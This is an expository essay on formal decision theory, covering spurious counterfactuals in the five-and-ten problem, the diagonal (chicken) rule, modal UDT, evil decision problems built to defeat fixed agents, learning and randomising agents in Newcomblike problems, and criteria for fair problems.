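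An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it cares only about money. *Embedded Agency* gives the following agent and world, here lightly rewritten, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 10: return 10
    if agent() == 5:  return 5

def agent():
    search for a long time for proofs of
        "if agent() = 5, then world() = x, and
         if agent() = 10, then world() = y"
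    if a proof turns up with x > y:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

If the search is long enough, it succeeds and the agent returns 5, even though the $10 note is better. Let S be the sentence "if agent() = 5, then world() = 5, and if agent() = 10, then world() = 0".

1. Suppose PA proves S. Then the agent finds that proof, or finds another one with x > y before it. Either way, it returns 5.
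2. If the agent returns 5, the world program returns 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half has the false premise that agent() = 10, so it is true as well.
3. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on the text of the two programs, so PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves "if S is provable, then S".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has not made a logical mistake. It takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would bring nothing, and the proof is correct because it takes the $5. Thinking longer will not expose an error, because S is true and the agent never takes the $10, so it never sees what would happen.

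Löb's theorem in its usual form covers proofs of any length, but a real program must stop searching at some point. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version for reasoners with limited resources, so a time limit does not by itself prevent the problem. A little uncertainty does not prevent it either. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the same reasoning within that 95 per cent.

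People may have equally odd beliefs about options they reject. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. That belief does no harm because it is about the worse option, whereas the formal agent's absurd belief is about the better one.

### Valid proofs that mislead

The program above is slightly rigged, as *Embedded Agency* notes. It takes the $10 by default, so finding a proof can only make it take the $5. A fairer agent would look for any proofs about what the two actions lead to, then take the action with the better proven payoff. Its choice would depend on which proofs it found first. Benson-Tilsen points out that to derive "I take the $5", such an agent must know that if "taking the $10 leads to 0" is provable, it will find that proof before any proof of a different payoff for the $10. Without this requirement, the agent could use the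 same argument to prove that it takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

An agent can try short proofs first to avoid acting on spurious ones. This works in the five-and-ten problem because the correct conditionals follow almost immediately from the text of world(), but it can fail in other problems, where spurious proofs may also be short.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that receives its proofs from a separate program. The agent checks each proof and takes an action if the proof validly shows that the action is best. The payoff is 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action. The program looks for a proof of the sentence X, "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 5, and if it does not, the payoff is at most 5". If X is provable, the program finds the proof, the agent accepts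 it and takes action 1, and X is therefore true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that X is provable, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5. The program that selects the proofs can therefore lead the agent to a worse action even though the agent checks that each proof is valid.

A designer could create such a supplier by accident. Suppose the world program performs a long calculation before it returns the 10. The natural proof that the other action yields 10 becomes much longer because it must account for the calculation. The spurious proof stays about as short as before because it can ignore that branch of the program. An agent that looks first at actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious one. If the long branch returned 0 instead of 10, action 1 would be the right choice, but the agent might still choose it because of a spurious proof.

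*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) attributes the problem to the logic. Most models of agency build on logics with the three properties that yield Löb's theorem, and the paper considers such models unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves. A logic that lacks one of these properties can block the derivation. However, provability in PA has all three, so changing the logic cannot help an agent that still acts on whatever PA proves. The other repairs keep PA and change the agent.

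### The diagonal step

Vladimir_Nesov's repair prevents the agent from proving what it will do. Before considering payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action, and if so, it takes that action at once. This rule is called the *diagonal step*, the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". The agent would contradict PA's proof about its action, just as Bob contradicts the prediction of the researchers' machine.

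An ordinary program cannot complete the check, because a search for a proof that does not exist never ends. The simplest version therefore gives the agent a provability oracle, an imaginary device that reports in one step whether PA proves a given sentence:

```
def agent():
    for a in (5, 10):
        if provable("agent() != a"):
            return a
    for a in (5, 10):
        payoff[a] = the u for which
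            provable("if agent() = a, then world() = u")
    return the action with the highest payoff
```

In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves from the text of world() that taking the $10 leads to 10. If PA also proved that taking the $10 leads to 0, the two conditionals would together imply that the agent does not take the $10, so PA would prove that too. The diagonal step would then make the agent take the $10, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, it cannot prove that taking the $10 leads to 0. The same argument applies to the $5. Each action therefore has exactly one provable payoff, and the agent takes the $10.

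A sound system never triggers the diagonal step. But because the step is in the code, PA cannot prove "the agent takes the $10", since it could then also prove that the agent does not take the $5. Someone who assumes that PA is sound can still prove outside PA that the agent takes the $10, as the previous paragraph did.

Benson-Tilsen is not satisfied with this solution, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its source code would keep the step or delete it. An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs cannot simply copy the rule, because taking any action to which it gives probability zero may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes exploration, which means taking each action at rare, unpredictable moments, as the analogous fix for such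 agents.

### Guarding a finite search

Without an oracle, an agent cannot make its choice permanently unprovable. If a program halts and returns 10, PA can prove this by following the computation to the end. But as Vladimir_Nesov observes, the agent only has to avoid finding such a proof until it has made its decision. This is possible if the designer knows how long the decision will take.

Suppose the agent searches through proofs in order of length, and the natural proofs, such as the proof that taking the $10 leads to 10, are at most L symbols long. Before comparing payoffs, the agent searches all proofs up to some greater length M. If one of them shows that it will not take a certain action, it takes that action. Now suppose there were a spurious proof, also at most L symbols long, that taking the $10 leads to 0. Combining it with the natural proof and adding a few lines would give a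 proof that the agent does not take the $10. This proof could be a little over 2L symbols long, so M must be at least that large for the agent to be sure of finding it.

If M is large enough to cover that length, the agent finds the disproof during its first search and takes the $10. PA would then have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, there is no spurious proof of length L or less, and the agent reaches the natural proofs. For example, if L is 1,000 symbols and joining the two proofs takes 20 more, M must be at least 2,020. If M were only 1,000, the argument would fail, because a spurious proof could fit within that limit while the disproof of the action exceeded it.

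This gives the same guarantee as the oracle version, but the designer has to know L. A commenter, endoself, objected that L may depend on the guard, since M is part of the agent's source code and raising it can lengthen proofs about the agent. Vladimir_Nesov agreed that this could happen, and replied that L must still be an upper bound after the designer has used it to set M.

This is easy to arrange in the five-and-ten problem and in Newcomb's problem, because the natural proofs use only the text of world() and hold for any agent. It is harder if Newcomb's predictor runs agent2(), a different program that returns the same value. The natural proof must then show that the two programs agree, which may require tracing the agent's code through the guarded search. If that makes the proof longer than M/2, then 2L is greater than M. If this happens for every M, no guard is long enough.

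### Choosing the order of the search

The diagonal step need not be a separate clause. Benson-Tilsen studies an agent with a provability oracle and, for each action, a list of payoffs the action might have. The agent goes down each list and records the first payoff that PA proves the action leads to. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The world's payoff depends only on the action, and PA can always prove the true conditional.

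For each action, such an agent records either the true payoff or the first payoff on the list. If it records a wrong payoff, then PA proves two different payoffs for the same action, and so proves that the agent does not take the action. PA can then prove that the action leads to any payoff, including the first on the list, so the agent must have stopped at that first payoff.

The first entries on the lists therefore decide what the agent does. These are some results for the five-and-ten problem, where the lists may also include payoffs that neither note provides:

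| First payoff tried for the $5 | First payoff tried for the $10 | Recorded for the $5 | Recorded for the $10 | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | $10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 10 | $10 |

In the top row, suppose PA proves that the agent does not take the $10. Then "taking the $10 leads to 0" is also provable. The agent tries that statement first, so it records 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and takes the $5. This reasoning can be formalised in PA, so PA proves that if "the agent does not take the $10" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take the $10. The third row also contains a spurious counterfactual, "taking the $5 leads to 0", but it does no harm because the $5 is the worse option.

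With two actions, and leaving ties aside, the agent misses the better action exactly when the first payoff it tries for that action is lower than both the first payoff it tries for the other action and the other action's true payoff. A designer who does not know the payoffs in advance can be sure of avoiding this only by starting every action's list at or above the highest possible payoff.

The bottom row shows why this works. If PA proved that the agent did not take the $10, the agent would record 100 for taking it. The agent would then take an action for which it had recorded 100 but not get 100, so PA would have proved a falsehood. Benson-Tilsen therefore regards this search order as a form of playing chicken, and concludes that it is the only strategy that guarantees the best result for this class of agents.

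### Modal UDT

*Modal UDT* applies this search order to a ranked list of outcomes:

```
for outcome in outcomes, from best to worst:
    for action in actions:
        if provable("if I take this action, I get this outcome"):
            return action
return a default action
```

The name comes from modal logic, which deals with operators such as □, read here as "PA proves that". *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to translate a program with an oracle into a formula. For example, an agent might take the $10 if PA proves that doing so leads to a payoff of 10, and otherwise take the $5. Let T stand for "the agent takes the $10" and W for "the payoff is 10". The agent's code gives T ↔ □(T → W), and the world's code gives W ↔ T. Substituting T for W gives T ↔ □(T → T). PA proves T → T because it is a tautology, so the right-hand side is true and the agent takes the $10.

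The agent cannot run the world program it lives in and can only check what PA proves about it. The agent's formula therefore mentions actions and outcomes only inside boxes. The world program can run the agent, so its formula may mention the agent's action outside a box. The restriction on the agent's formula is enough to let us calculate how both programs behave.

Modal UDT has no explicit diagonal step, so it can sometimes prove that it will not take a certain action, as *Third-person counterfactuals* notes. This is harmless. If PA proves that the agent does not take an action, it also proves that if the agent takes the action, the best outcome follows, because the premise of that conditional is provably false. The agent then finds a suitable proof while it is still checking the best outcome. This proof may concern a different action, but whichever action the agent takes, PA has proved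 that it leads to the best outcome. If PA is sound, the agent gets that outcome.

### A problem where playing chicken gives the wrong answer

Benja Fallenstein devised a variant of the five-and-ten problem that modal UDT gets wrong. The agent has two actions, and there are three possible outcomes. Action 2 always leads to the middle outcome. Action 1 leads to the worst outcome if PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, and to the best outcome otherwise.

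Modal UDT takes action 2 and gets the middle outcome, even though the exception looks irrelevant. If PA is sound, it doesn't prove that an agent won't take action 1 when the agent does take it. An agent that always takes action 1, without searching for proofs, gets the best outcome as long as PA is consistent.

The derivation uses a sentence C: "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it does not take action 1".

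1. Suppose PA proves C. Taking action 1 when PA proves that one does not take it is exactly the condition for the worst outcome. So PA proves "action 1 leads to the worst outcome".
2. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. PA always proves "action 2 leads to the middle outcome", so the search must have stopped before reaching that sentence. The agent must therefore have found a proof that action 1 leads to the best outcome or to the middle one.
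3. PA now proves two different outcomes for action 1, so it proves that the agent does not take action 1. Given the supposition in step 1, we have shown that C is true.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if C is provable, then C". By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

By step 1, PA then proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome. With this established, we can follow the search:

| Sentence the agent checks | Does PA prove it? |
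|---|---|
| Action 1 leads to the best outcome | No. PA would then prove that the agent does not take action 1, and the agent would take it. |
| Action 2 leads to the best outcome | No. PA would then prove that the agent does not take action 2, and the agent would take it. |
| Action 1 leads to the middle outcome | No. PA would then prove that the agent does not take action 1, which would make the sentence in the top row provable. |
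| Action 2 leads to the middle outcome | Yes. The agent takes action 2. |

An agent with an explicit diagonal step makes the same choice, and the cause is easier to see in its code. PA's axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, but also of other structures, called nonstandard models. These contain additional "numbers", one of which can count as a proof inside the model even though no such proof exists. PA proves a sentence only if it holds in all of PA's models. So when the agent searches for what PA proves about action 1, it is in effect checking what happens in every model where it takes action 1.

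The agent takes action 2 in the model that contains only the ordinary numbers. It takes action 1 only in models that contain a fictitious proof that it does not, because the diagonal step then makes it take that action. But the world program in those models also responds to the fictitious proof, and returns the worst outcome. The diagonal step ensures that each action is taken in at least one model, but those models may not show what the action would really lead to.

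The test for spurious counterfactuals in *Third-person counterfactuals* does not detect this error. The test counts an action as leading to an outcome only if PA proves the conditional and does not prove that the agent refrains from the action. "Action 1 leads to the worst outcome" passes, because if PA proved that the agent does not take action 1, the agent would take it. "Action 2 leads to the middle outcome" also passes, so by this test the agent knows what each action leads to and has chosen correctly. Some other failures are detectable. For example, if action 1 is rewarded only when PA is consistent and action 2 only when PA is inconsistent, PA proves no outcome for either action, and the agent falls back on its default.

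*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* locates the error using a similar problem in which the payoff does not depend on proofs about the agent:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        if PA is consistent: return 10
        else: return 0
    else: return 5

def agent():
    if provable("if agent() = 1, then world() = 10"):
        return 1
    else:
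        return 2
```

Taking action 1 would bring 10, since PA is consistent, but the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. PA proves that action 1 leads to 0, by the following argument. Suppose the agent took action 1 and got 10. The payoff implies that PA is consistent. The agent took action 1 because its search succeeded, so PA proves that action 1 leads to 10. PA can also verify that the search succeeded, so it proves that the agent takes action 1. PA therefore proves that the payoff is 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so the payoff could not have been 10.

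According to the post, the mistake is to reason from the action back to its cause. The agent acts because its search succeeded, so supposing that it takes action 1 leads to supposing that the search succeeded, along with everything that success implies about PA. Causal models avoid this by cutting the links between an action and its causes before the action's consequences are worked out. The post notes that we do not yet have a good equivalent for logical facts.

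The same example counts against Scott Garrabrant's informal conjecture that proof length can tell genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones, because the misleading conditional has the shorter proof. If the agent searches only proofs up to length n, PA still proves the misleading conditional, that action 1 leads to 0, and the length of the proof grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove that action 1 leads to 10, by running the agent and showing that it takes action 2. But any such proof must be longer than n, because the agent would otherwise find it and take action 1.

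A stronger proof system helps in Fallenstein's example. Suppose modal UDT searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, while the world program still checks only what PA proves. If the agent takes action 1, it must have found a proof that action 1 leads to the best outcome. PA can verify that this proof exists, so PA proves that the agent takes action 1 and, if PA is consistent, does not also prove the opposite. The agent can carry out this argument in its stronger system, so it proves that action 1 leads to the best outcome and takes that action. But if the world program also uses the stronger system, the original derivation applies again and the agent goes back to action 2.

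## Problems built to defeat one fixed agent

Fallenstein's variant of the five-and-ten problem defeats modal UDT by making the payoff depend on what PA proves about the agent. A cruder method is to make the payoff depend directly on which decision theory the agent runs. In 2012 the LessWrong user drnickbone gave an example called "Discrimination". Omega, the forum's usual name for a reliable predictor, sets out the two boxes from Newcomb's problem. It leaves the opaque box empty if it detects that the chooser runs timeless decision theory (TDT), and otherwise puts $1,000,000 in it.

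Anyone can design a problem that defeats any theory, or one that makes a bad theory win. One commenter imagined "Alphabetic Decision Theory", which picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and an Omega that pays its followers $1,000 and tortures everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that every theory can be defeated this way, but they don't think such problems show which theory is better for making decisions. drnickbone was more interested in problems where Omega never examines how the chooser thinks.

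### Filling the boxes by simulation

In the first of these problems, Omega announces that before the chooser came in, it simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box, and left it empty if the simulated agent took both. The transparent box holds $1,000 either way. Two choosers who take the same boxes get the same money, whatever theories they follow.

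| What TDT recommends | Opaque box | A TDT agent gets | Someone else who takes both boxes gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A TDT agent treats its own choice and the simulated agent's choice as the output of a single computation, so it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. Other agents can work out that the simulated agent took one box, so they can safely take both. They gain only $1,000 more here, but drnickbone notes that the transparent box could hold much more. If it held $999,000, TDT agents would still take one box and get $1,000,000, while the others would get $1,999,000.

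Switching theories doesn't help a TDT agent. If it responded to the announcement by rewriting itself as a causal decision theorist, the simulated agent would too, and the opaque box would be empty.

A TDT agent with a slightly different program might do better if it could prove that its choice was separate from the simulated agent's. drnickbone objected that agents that separate themselves so easily might also defect against each other in a prisoner's dilemma and cooperate only with exact copies, and that each variant would still have its own problem, in which Omega simulates that variant.

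TDT agents can also do worse than causal decision theorists when Omega doesn't single out TDT. In one commenter's version, Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a causal decision theorist. The causal decision theorist takes both boxes, so the opaque box is full half the time. TDT agents then average $500,000 and causal decision theorists average $501,000. TDT agents still can't improve their result by taking both boxes, because then the opaque box would always be empty.

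This construction harms only theories that recommend taking one box, because if Omega always simulates a causal decision theorist, the opaque box is empty and nobody can get more than $1,000. drnickbone's ten-box problem is more general. The chooser may take only one of ten numbered boxes, and exactly one contains $1,000,000. Omega has simulated a TDT agent many times and put the prize in the box that the agent is least likely to take. If several boxes tie, Omega uses the one with the lowest number.

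The probabilities of the ten boxes add up to 1, so the least likely box has a probability of at most one tenth. The TDT agent therefore wins at most one time in ten. An outsider who can work out the TDT agent's probabilities wins every time. With a hundred boxes, the TDT agent would win at most one time in a hundred. The argument doesn't depend on how TDT works, and a commenter pointed out that any other theory could take its place.

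### The same construction in provability logic

Some readers doubted that these problems were coherent. If Omega always tells the truth, it must also have told the simulated agent the truth about an earlier simulation, and so on without end. One commenter suggested that Omega should say, "Either I have already run the simulation, or you are in it." Another observed that both runs can finish because nobody tells either agent its own output in advance, and a third asked for a theorem and a proof.

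Fallenstein provided these in January 2015, using the provability logic GL. The definitions are as follows:

- An *agent* is a list of formulas A₁, …, Aₘ, one for each action. Aᵢ means "the agent takes action i", and GL proves that exactly one of the formulas is true.
- A *world* is a similar list U₁, …, Uₙ, with one formula for each outcome, from best to worst.
- A *decision problem* P is a world with blanks for the agent's formulas.
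- A *decision theory* T is an agent with blanks for the world's formulas. As in modal UDT, these blanks may appear only inside boxes.

To find out what T does when it faces P, we need an agent A that satisfies A ↔ T(P(A)). The agent A appears on both sides, but every blank in T is inside a box, so every A on the right-hand side is too. By the fixed-point theorem, the result in *A primer on provability logic* about self-reference inside boxes, such an agent exists, and its action and the outcome P(A) are well defined.

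An *evil problem* simulates one fixed agent and rewards whoever acts differently from it. Fallenstein builds one for any decision theory T with at least two actions and two outcomes:

1. Write a template F(a, b) that compares two agents' actions. It gives the best outcome if a and b act differently and the second-best outcome if they act the same.
2. Find an agent B that satisfies B ↔ T(F(B, B)). The fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is one.
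3. Put B in the second blank and leave the first blank open. This gives the decision problem P(a) = F(a, B).
4. P(B) is the same as F(B, B), so B ↔ T(P(B)). This is the condition that defines what T does when it faces P. B is therefore T's own action on this very problem.
5. T acts the same as B, so it gets the second-best outcome. An agent that always takes some other action gets the best one.

Step 4 lets the problem refer to T's behaviour on that same problem without the endless simulations that readers worried about. The problem is extensional, meaning that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. This is provable in GL because the open blank in P never appears inside a box. Since the construction works for every T, no modal decision theory does as well as possible on every extensional problem.

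In modal UDT's own evil problem, with two actions and two outcomes, modal UDT always matches itself, so PA proves that it does not get the best outcome. If PA also proved that one of the actions leads to the best outcome, modal UDT would take that action, but PA would prove that it does not. PA therefore cannot prove this of either action, as in Fallenstein's variant of the five-and-ten problem. Modal UDT moves on to the second-best outcome, immediately proves that action 1 leads to it, and takes action 1. An agent that always takes action 2 gets the best outcome.

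A version of modal UDT with suitable extra axioms about PA's consistency can also win here. It can prove that the original agent takes action 1, so it takes action 2. But it is a different agent, and another evil problem can be built to defeat it.

All these problems need a world that can respond to what a particular agent would do. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) proves a related impossibility theorem using rewards that depend on the agent's policy, and explains why the theorem does not apply to AIXI. AIXI's environment can respond to past data and to AIXI's decision, but not to the policy that produced the decision. This restriction does not hold for an agent that is part of its environment.

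### Learning from repeated rounds

We might expect an agent that repeatedly faces its evil problem to notice that it keeps losing. Suppose the agent may take one of two boxes, one pretty and one plain. The pretty box itself is worth $10 to the agent. In each round, Omega predicts which box the agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other.

The agent starts with the pretty box. After each round, it calculates what each box would have paid, then takes the box with the higher total so far.

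| Round | Pretty box's total so far | Plain box's total so far | Agent takes | Pretty box pays | Plain box pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | pretty | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $10 | $1,000 | plain | $1,010 | $0 |
| 3 | $1,020 | $1,000 | pretty | $10 | $1,000 |
| 4 | $1,030 | $2,000 | plain | $1,010 | $0 |
| 5 | $2,040 | $2,000 | pretty | $10 | $1,000 |

The agent nearly always alternates. But each pair of rounds adds $20 more to the pretty box's total than to the plain box's, so about once in a hundred rounds the agent takes the pretty box twice in a row.

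To find the long-run frequency, let p be the share of rounds in which the agent takes the pretty box. The plain box contains the $1,000 in those rounds, so it would pay 1,000p on average. The pretty box contains the money in the other rounds, so it would pay 10 + 1,000(1 − p). If one average rises above the other, the agent takes that box more often, which brings its average down. The averages therefore settle where they are equal, so 1,000p = 10 + 1,000(1 − p) and p = 0.505.

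The agent takes the pretty box 50.5 per cent of the time and thinks each box is worth $505. But it never gets the $1,000. It gets $10 when it takes the pretty box and nothing when it takes the plain one, so it earns $5.05 a round on average. The example was introduced in a forum post as an objection to a theorem about asymptotic decision theory. The post gives the figures as 50.25 per cent, $502.50 and $5.025, which cannot be right, because at that frequency the pretty box would average $507.50 and the agent would start taking it more often.

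Both of the learner's estimates are correct. Someone who always took the plain box, while Omega went on predicting the learner, would average $505. The learner's mistake is using these averages to predict its own winnings. A box's average includes the rounds in which the learner took the other box, and that box contained money only in those rounds.

An agent that counts only the payoffs it has received does slightly better. It learns that the pretty box pays $10 and the plain box pays nothing, so it settles on the pretty box. Its $10 is nearly twice $5.05, but an outsider who took the plain box would get $1,000.

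*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) is about agents that learn in this way, from received rewards alone. One such agent holds an auction in every round among hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder, which pays what it promised and collects the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money.

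The test case is the Simplified Adversarial Offer. A safe option always pays 1/2. A risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that chooses deterministically cannot face this offer without contradiction, because the option it expects to choose is always worse than the other. The auction avoids this contradiction. A hypothesis that recommends the safe option and promises 1/2 never loses money, and the agent learns to take the safe option in almost every round.

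The agent still has *regret*, the difference between its total reward and what the best single option would have given over the same rounds. The risky option would have given 1 in nearly every round, so the agent's regret is 1/2 per round. No deterministic agent can reduce regret below 1/4 per round. An agent that takes each option half the time has a regret of 1/4, but its reward is also only 1/4 per round, while either option alone would have given 1/2.

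A diagonal argument also limits these agents. Suppose one of them needed no more computing power than its hypotheses. A hypothesis could then calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise the highest possible reward. The agent would never test this hypothesis, although the theory requires it to. The agent therefore needs somewhat more computing power than the hypotheses it considers.

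### Choosing at random

A natural reply to these problems is to toss a coin. Suppose Omega knows the agent's probabilities but can't see how the coin lands, and puts the $1,000 in whichever box the agent is less likely to take. An agent that takes the pretty and plain boxes with equal probability finds the money half the time and averages $505. One commenter thought problems like this are why decision theories have to allow random choice, and compared them to choosing a combination for a safe that a thief will try to guess.

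*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies problems in which the rewards depend on the agent's probabilities as well as its actions. In its version of Death in Damascus, the traveller gets 10 if he avoids Death and 0 if he doesn't. Always going to the same city earns 0, while choosing between the cities with equal probability earns 5 on average, the highest possible average.

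But an agent that can randomise does not necessarily learn to do it well. Bell and colleagues consider agents that learn a value for each action and increasingly choose the actions with the highest values. They prove that if such an agent settles on a policy, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it uses is at least as good as any other when the environment is responding to that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5, but the only ratifiable policy is to always take both.

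Some agents never settle on a policy. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest current value cannot settle on the even mixture in Death in Damascus. Bell and colleagues also ran agents on a version of rock, paper, scissors in which a loss is ten times as large as a win and the opponent uses the same probabilities as the agent. Some of these agents kept switching between moves in cycles that grew longer. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes these results as a reason to evaluate whole policies more directly, and implements an agent for small Newcomb-like problems.

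Randomising can also remove the regret in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. If the agent tosses a fair coin that is independent of the prediction, the risky option pays 1/2 on average, the same as the safe one. But Oesterheld and colleagues reject the idea that rational agents must randomise to minimise regret. They describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which p is the probability of taking one box. Taking one box pays 1/4 + p/2, and taking both pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes one box earns 3/4 with a regret of 1/4, while one that always takes both has no regret but earns only 1/4.

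The ten-box problem weakens the case for randomising in another way. When Omega predicts whoever is choosing, randomising does not guarantee a win, but nobody else can do better. In the ten-box problem, Omega simulates one fixed agent, so others can use that agent's probabilities to find the prize.

| What the fixed agent does | Where the prize is | Fixed agent's chance | Informed outsider's chance |
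|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes box 1 | Box 2 | 0% | 100% |
| Always takes box 7 | Box 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Takes box 4 with probability 1% and each other box with probability 11% | Box 4 | 1% | 100% |
| Takes each box with probability 10% | Box 1 | 10% | 100% |

The fixed agent does best by choosing evenly, but this creates a tie, and the tie-breaking rule tells outsiders to take box 1.

One commenter proposed putting a random bit in each TDT agent's source code. Agents with a 0 would take box 1, and agents with a 1 would take box 2. If Omega simulates only one kind of agent, the prize goes in the box that the other kind takes, so an agent whose bit is independent of the simulated agent's wins half the time. But Omega could simulate both kinds of agent. Boxes 1 and 2 would then each be chosen half the time, the prize would go in box 3, and no TDT agent would find it.

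The outsiders' advantage over an evenly randomising agent depends on exact probabilities. If the agent is slightly less likely to take box 7 than the others, the prize goes in box 7, and an outsider has to know the probabilities precisely enough to notice the difference. A real predictor might not know them that precisely either. Bell and colleagues point out that extracting exact probabilities from an agent's source code may be infeasible, but that a predictor can always estimate them by sampling. When an agent chooses evenly, chance largely determines which box comes up least often in a sample, so an outsider who took box 1 would win only slightly more than one time in ten.

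Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a construction that does not depend on such small differences. The chooser can take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box. The opaque box is empty if a given decision theory permits taking it, and otherwise contains $2,000. Whoever fills the opaque box only has to work out what the theory permits and does not need to predict the chooser.

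If the theory permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 and a rival who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If it permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing and a rival who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If it permits either box, or tells its followers to choose at random, the opaque box is empty. A follower who tosses a fair coin then averages $500, while a rival who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.

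A follower of a theory that permits either box may happen to take the transparent one and do as well as anyone. One could therefore refine the theory to require the transparent box in this problem. But the refined theory has its own version of the problem, and if it requires the transparent box there too, the opaque box contains $2,000.

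## What makes a challenge to an agent fair

Skalse's construction works against every decision theory, so losing to it is no reason to switch theories. But an agent that takes the $5 note when it could have had the $10 note makes a mistake that another theory could avoid. Researchers have tried to separate the two cases by defining a class of fair problems, on which a good theory should do at least as well as any rival.

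### Payoffs that depend only on behaviour

Causal decision theory suits problems in which the payoff depends only on what the agent physically does. Newcomb's problem is not one of these, because its payoff also depends on a prediction of the agent's choice. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) proposes a wider class, in which the payoff may depend on what the agent does or on what a predictor expects it to do, but on nothing else about the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a similar condition when they argue that agents using functional decision theory earn more than others.

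The test rules out problems that penalise an agent for how it thinks, such as drnickbone's "Discrimination". A commenter on *Identity and quining in UDT*, a forum post by Vanessa Kosoy, gave a more drastic example, in which a proton beam destroys any computer that starts to run a certain algorithm. The algorithm never makes a choice, so its bad result can't be used to judge how it chooses.

The test allows the problem in which Omega simulates a TDT agent and fills the opaque box according to what that agent chooses. If the player uses TDT, the simulation predicts the player's own behaviour, which the test permits. Any other player is a different agent from the one simulated, and its payoff depends only on which boxes it takes. The problem therefore passes the test for every player, even though a TDT player earns less than the others.

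### Extensional problems

Fallenstein's work on evil problems uses a condition that we can check formally. Let a and b be the formulas that describe two agents' actions, and let P(a) and P(b) describe the outcomes they get in problem P. The problem is *extensional* if

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

holds for every pair of agents. In words, two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. The problem is *provably* extensional if GL proves the formula.

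Evil problems pass easily, because the simulated agent is a fixed part of the world program, like the $1,000 in the transparent box.

The condition does exclude some predictors. Suppose a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent will take that box alone. One agent always takes one box. Another takes one box if PA is consistent and both boxes otherwise. Since PA is consistent, both agents take one box. PA can prove this about the first agent, but a proof about the second would also prove PA's consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. So the first agent gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing.

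| Problem | Does the payoff depend only on the action and a prediction of it? | Is it extensional? |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that runs the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that looks for a proof | Yes | No |
| "Discrimination" | No | No |
| An evil problem | Yes | Yes |

Extensionality therefore excludes any predictor that treats two agents differently when they behave the same way. This is a serious restriction, because real predictors often do this.

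A problem can also be extensional without being provably so. In Fallenstein's variant of the five-and-ten problem, action 1 leads to the worst outcome if PA proves that the agent does not take it, and to the best outcome otherwise. If PA is sound, every agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome, so the problem is extensional. But suppose an agent takes action 1 only if PA is consistent. It gets the best outcome only if PA does not prove its own inconsistency, and this does not follow from PA's consistency. GL therefore cannot prove that this agent does as well as one that always takes action 1.

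### Rivals that know more

No version of modal UDT wins every extensional problem, since each has its own evil problem. Fallenstein nevertheless proved in 2014 that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true sentence that modal UDT could add to PA as an axiom to get the best outcome available. Modal UDT, as before, goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. The proof runs as follows:

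1. In an extensional problem, each action leads to the same outcome whoever takes it. There is therefore a true table of actions and outcomes. Add this table to PA as an axiom.
2. Let j be the best outcome in the table, and let i be the first action that leads to it. If the agent takes action i, it acts like an agent that always takes action i, so by extensionality it gets the same outcome. By the new axiom, that outcome is j. The agent can therefore prove "if I take action i, I get outcome j", and its search stops at this sentence at the latest.
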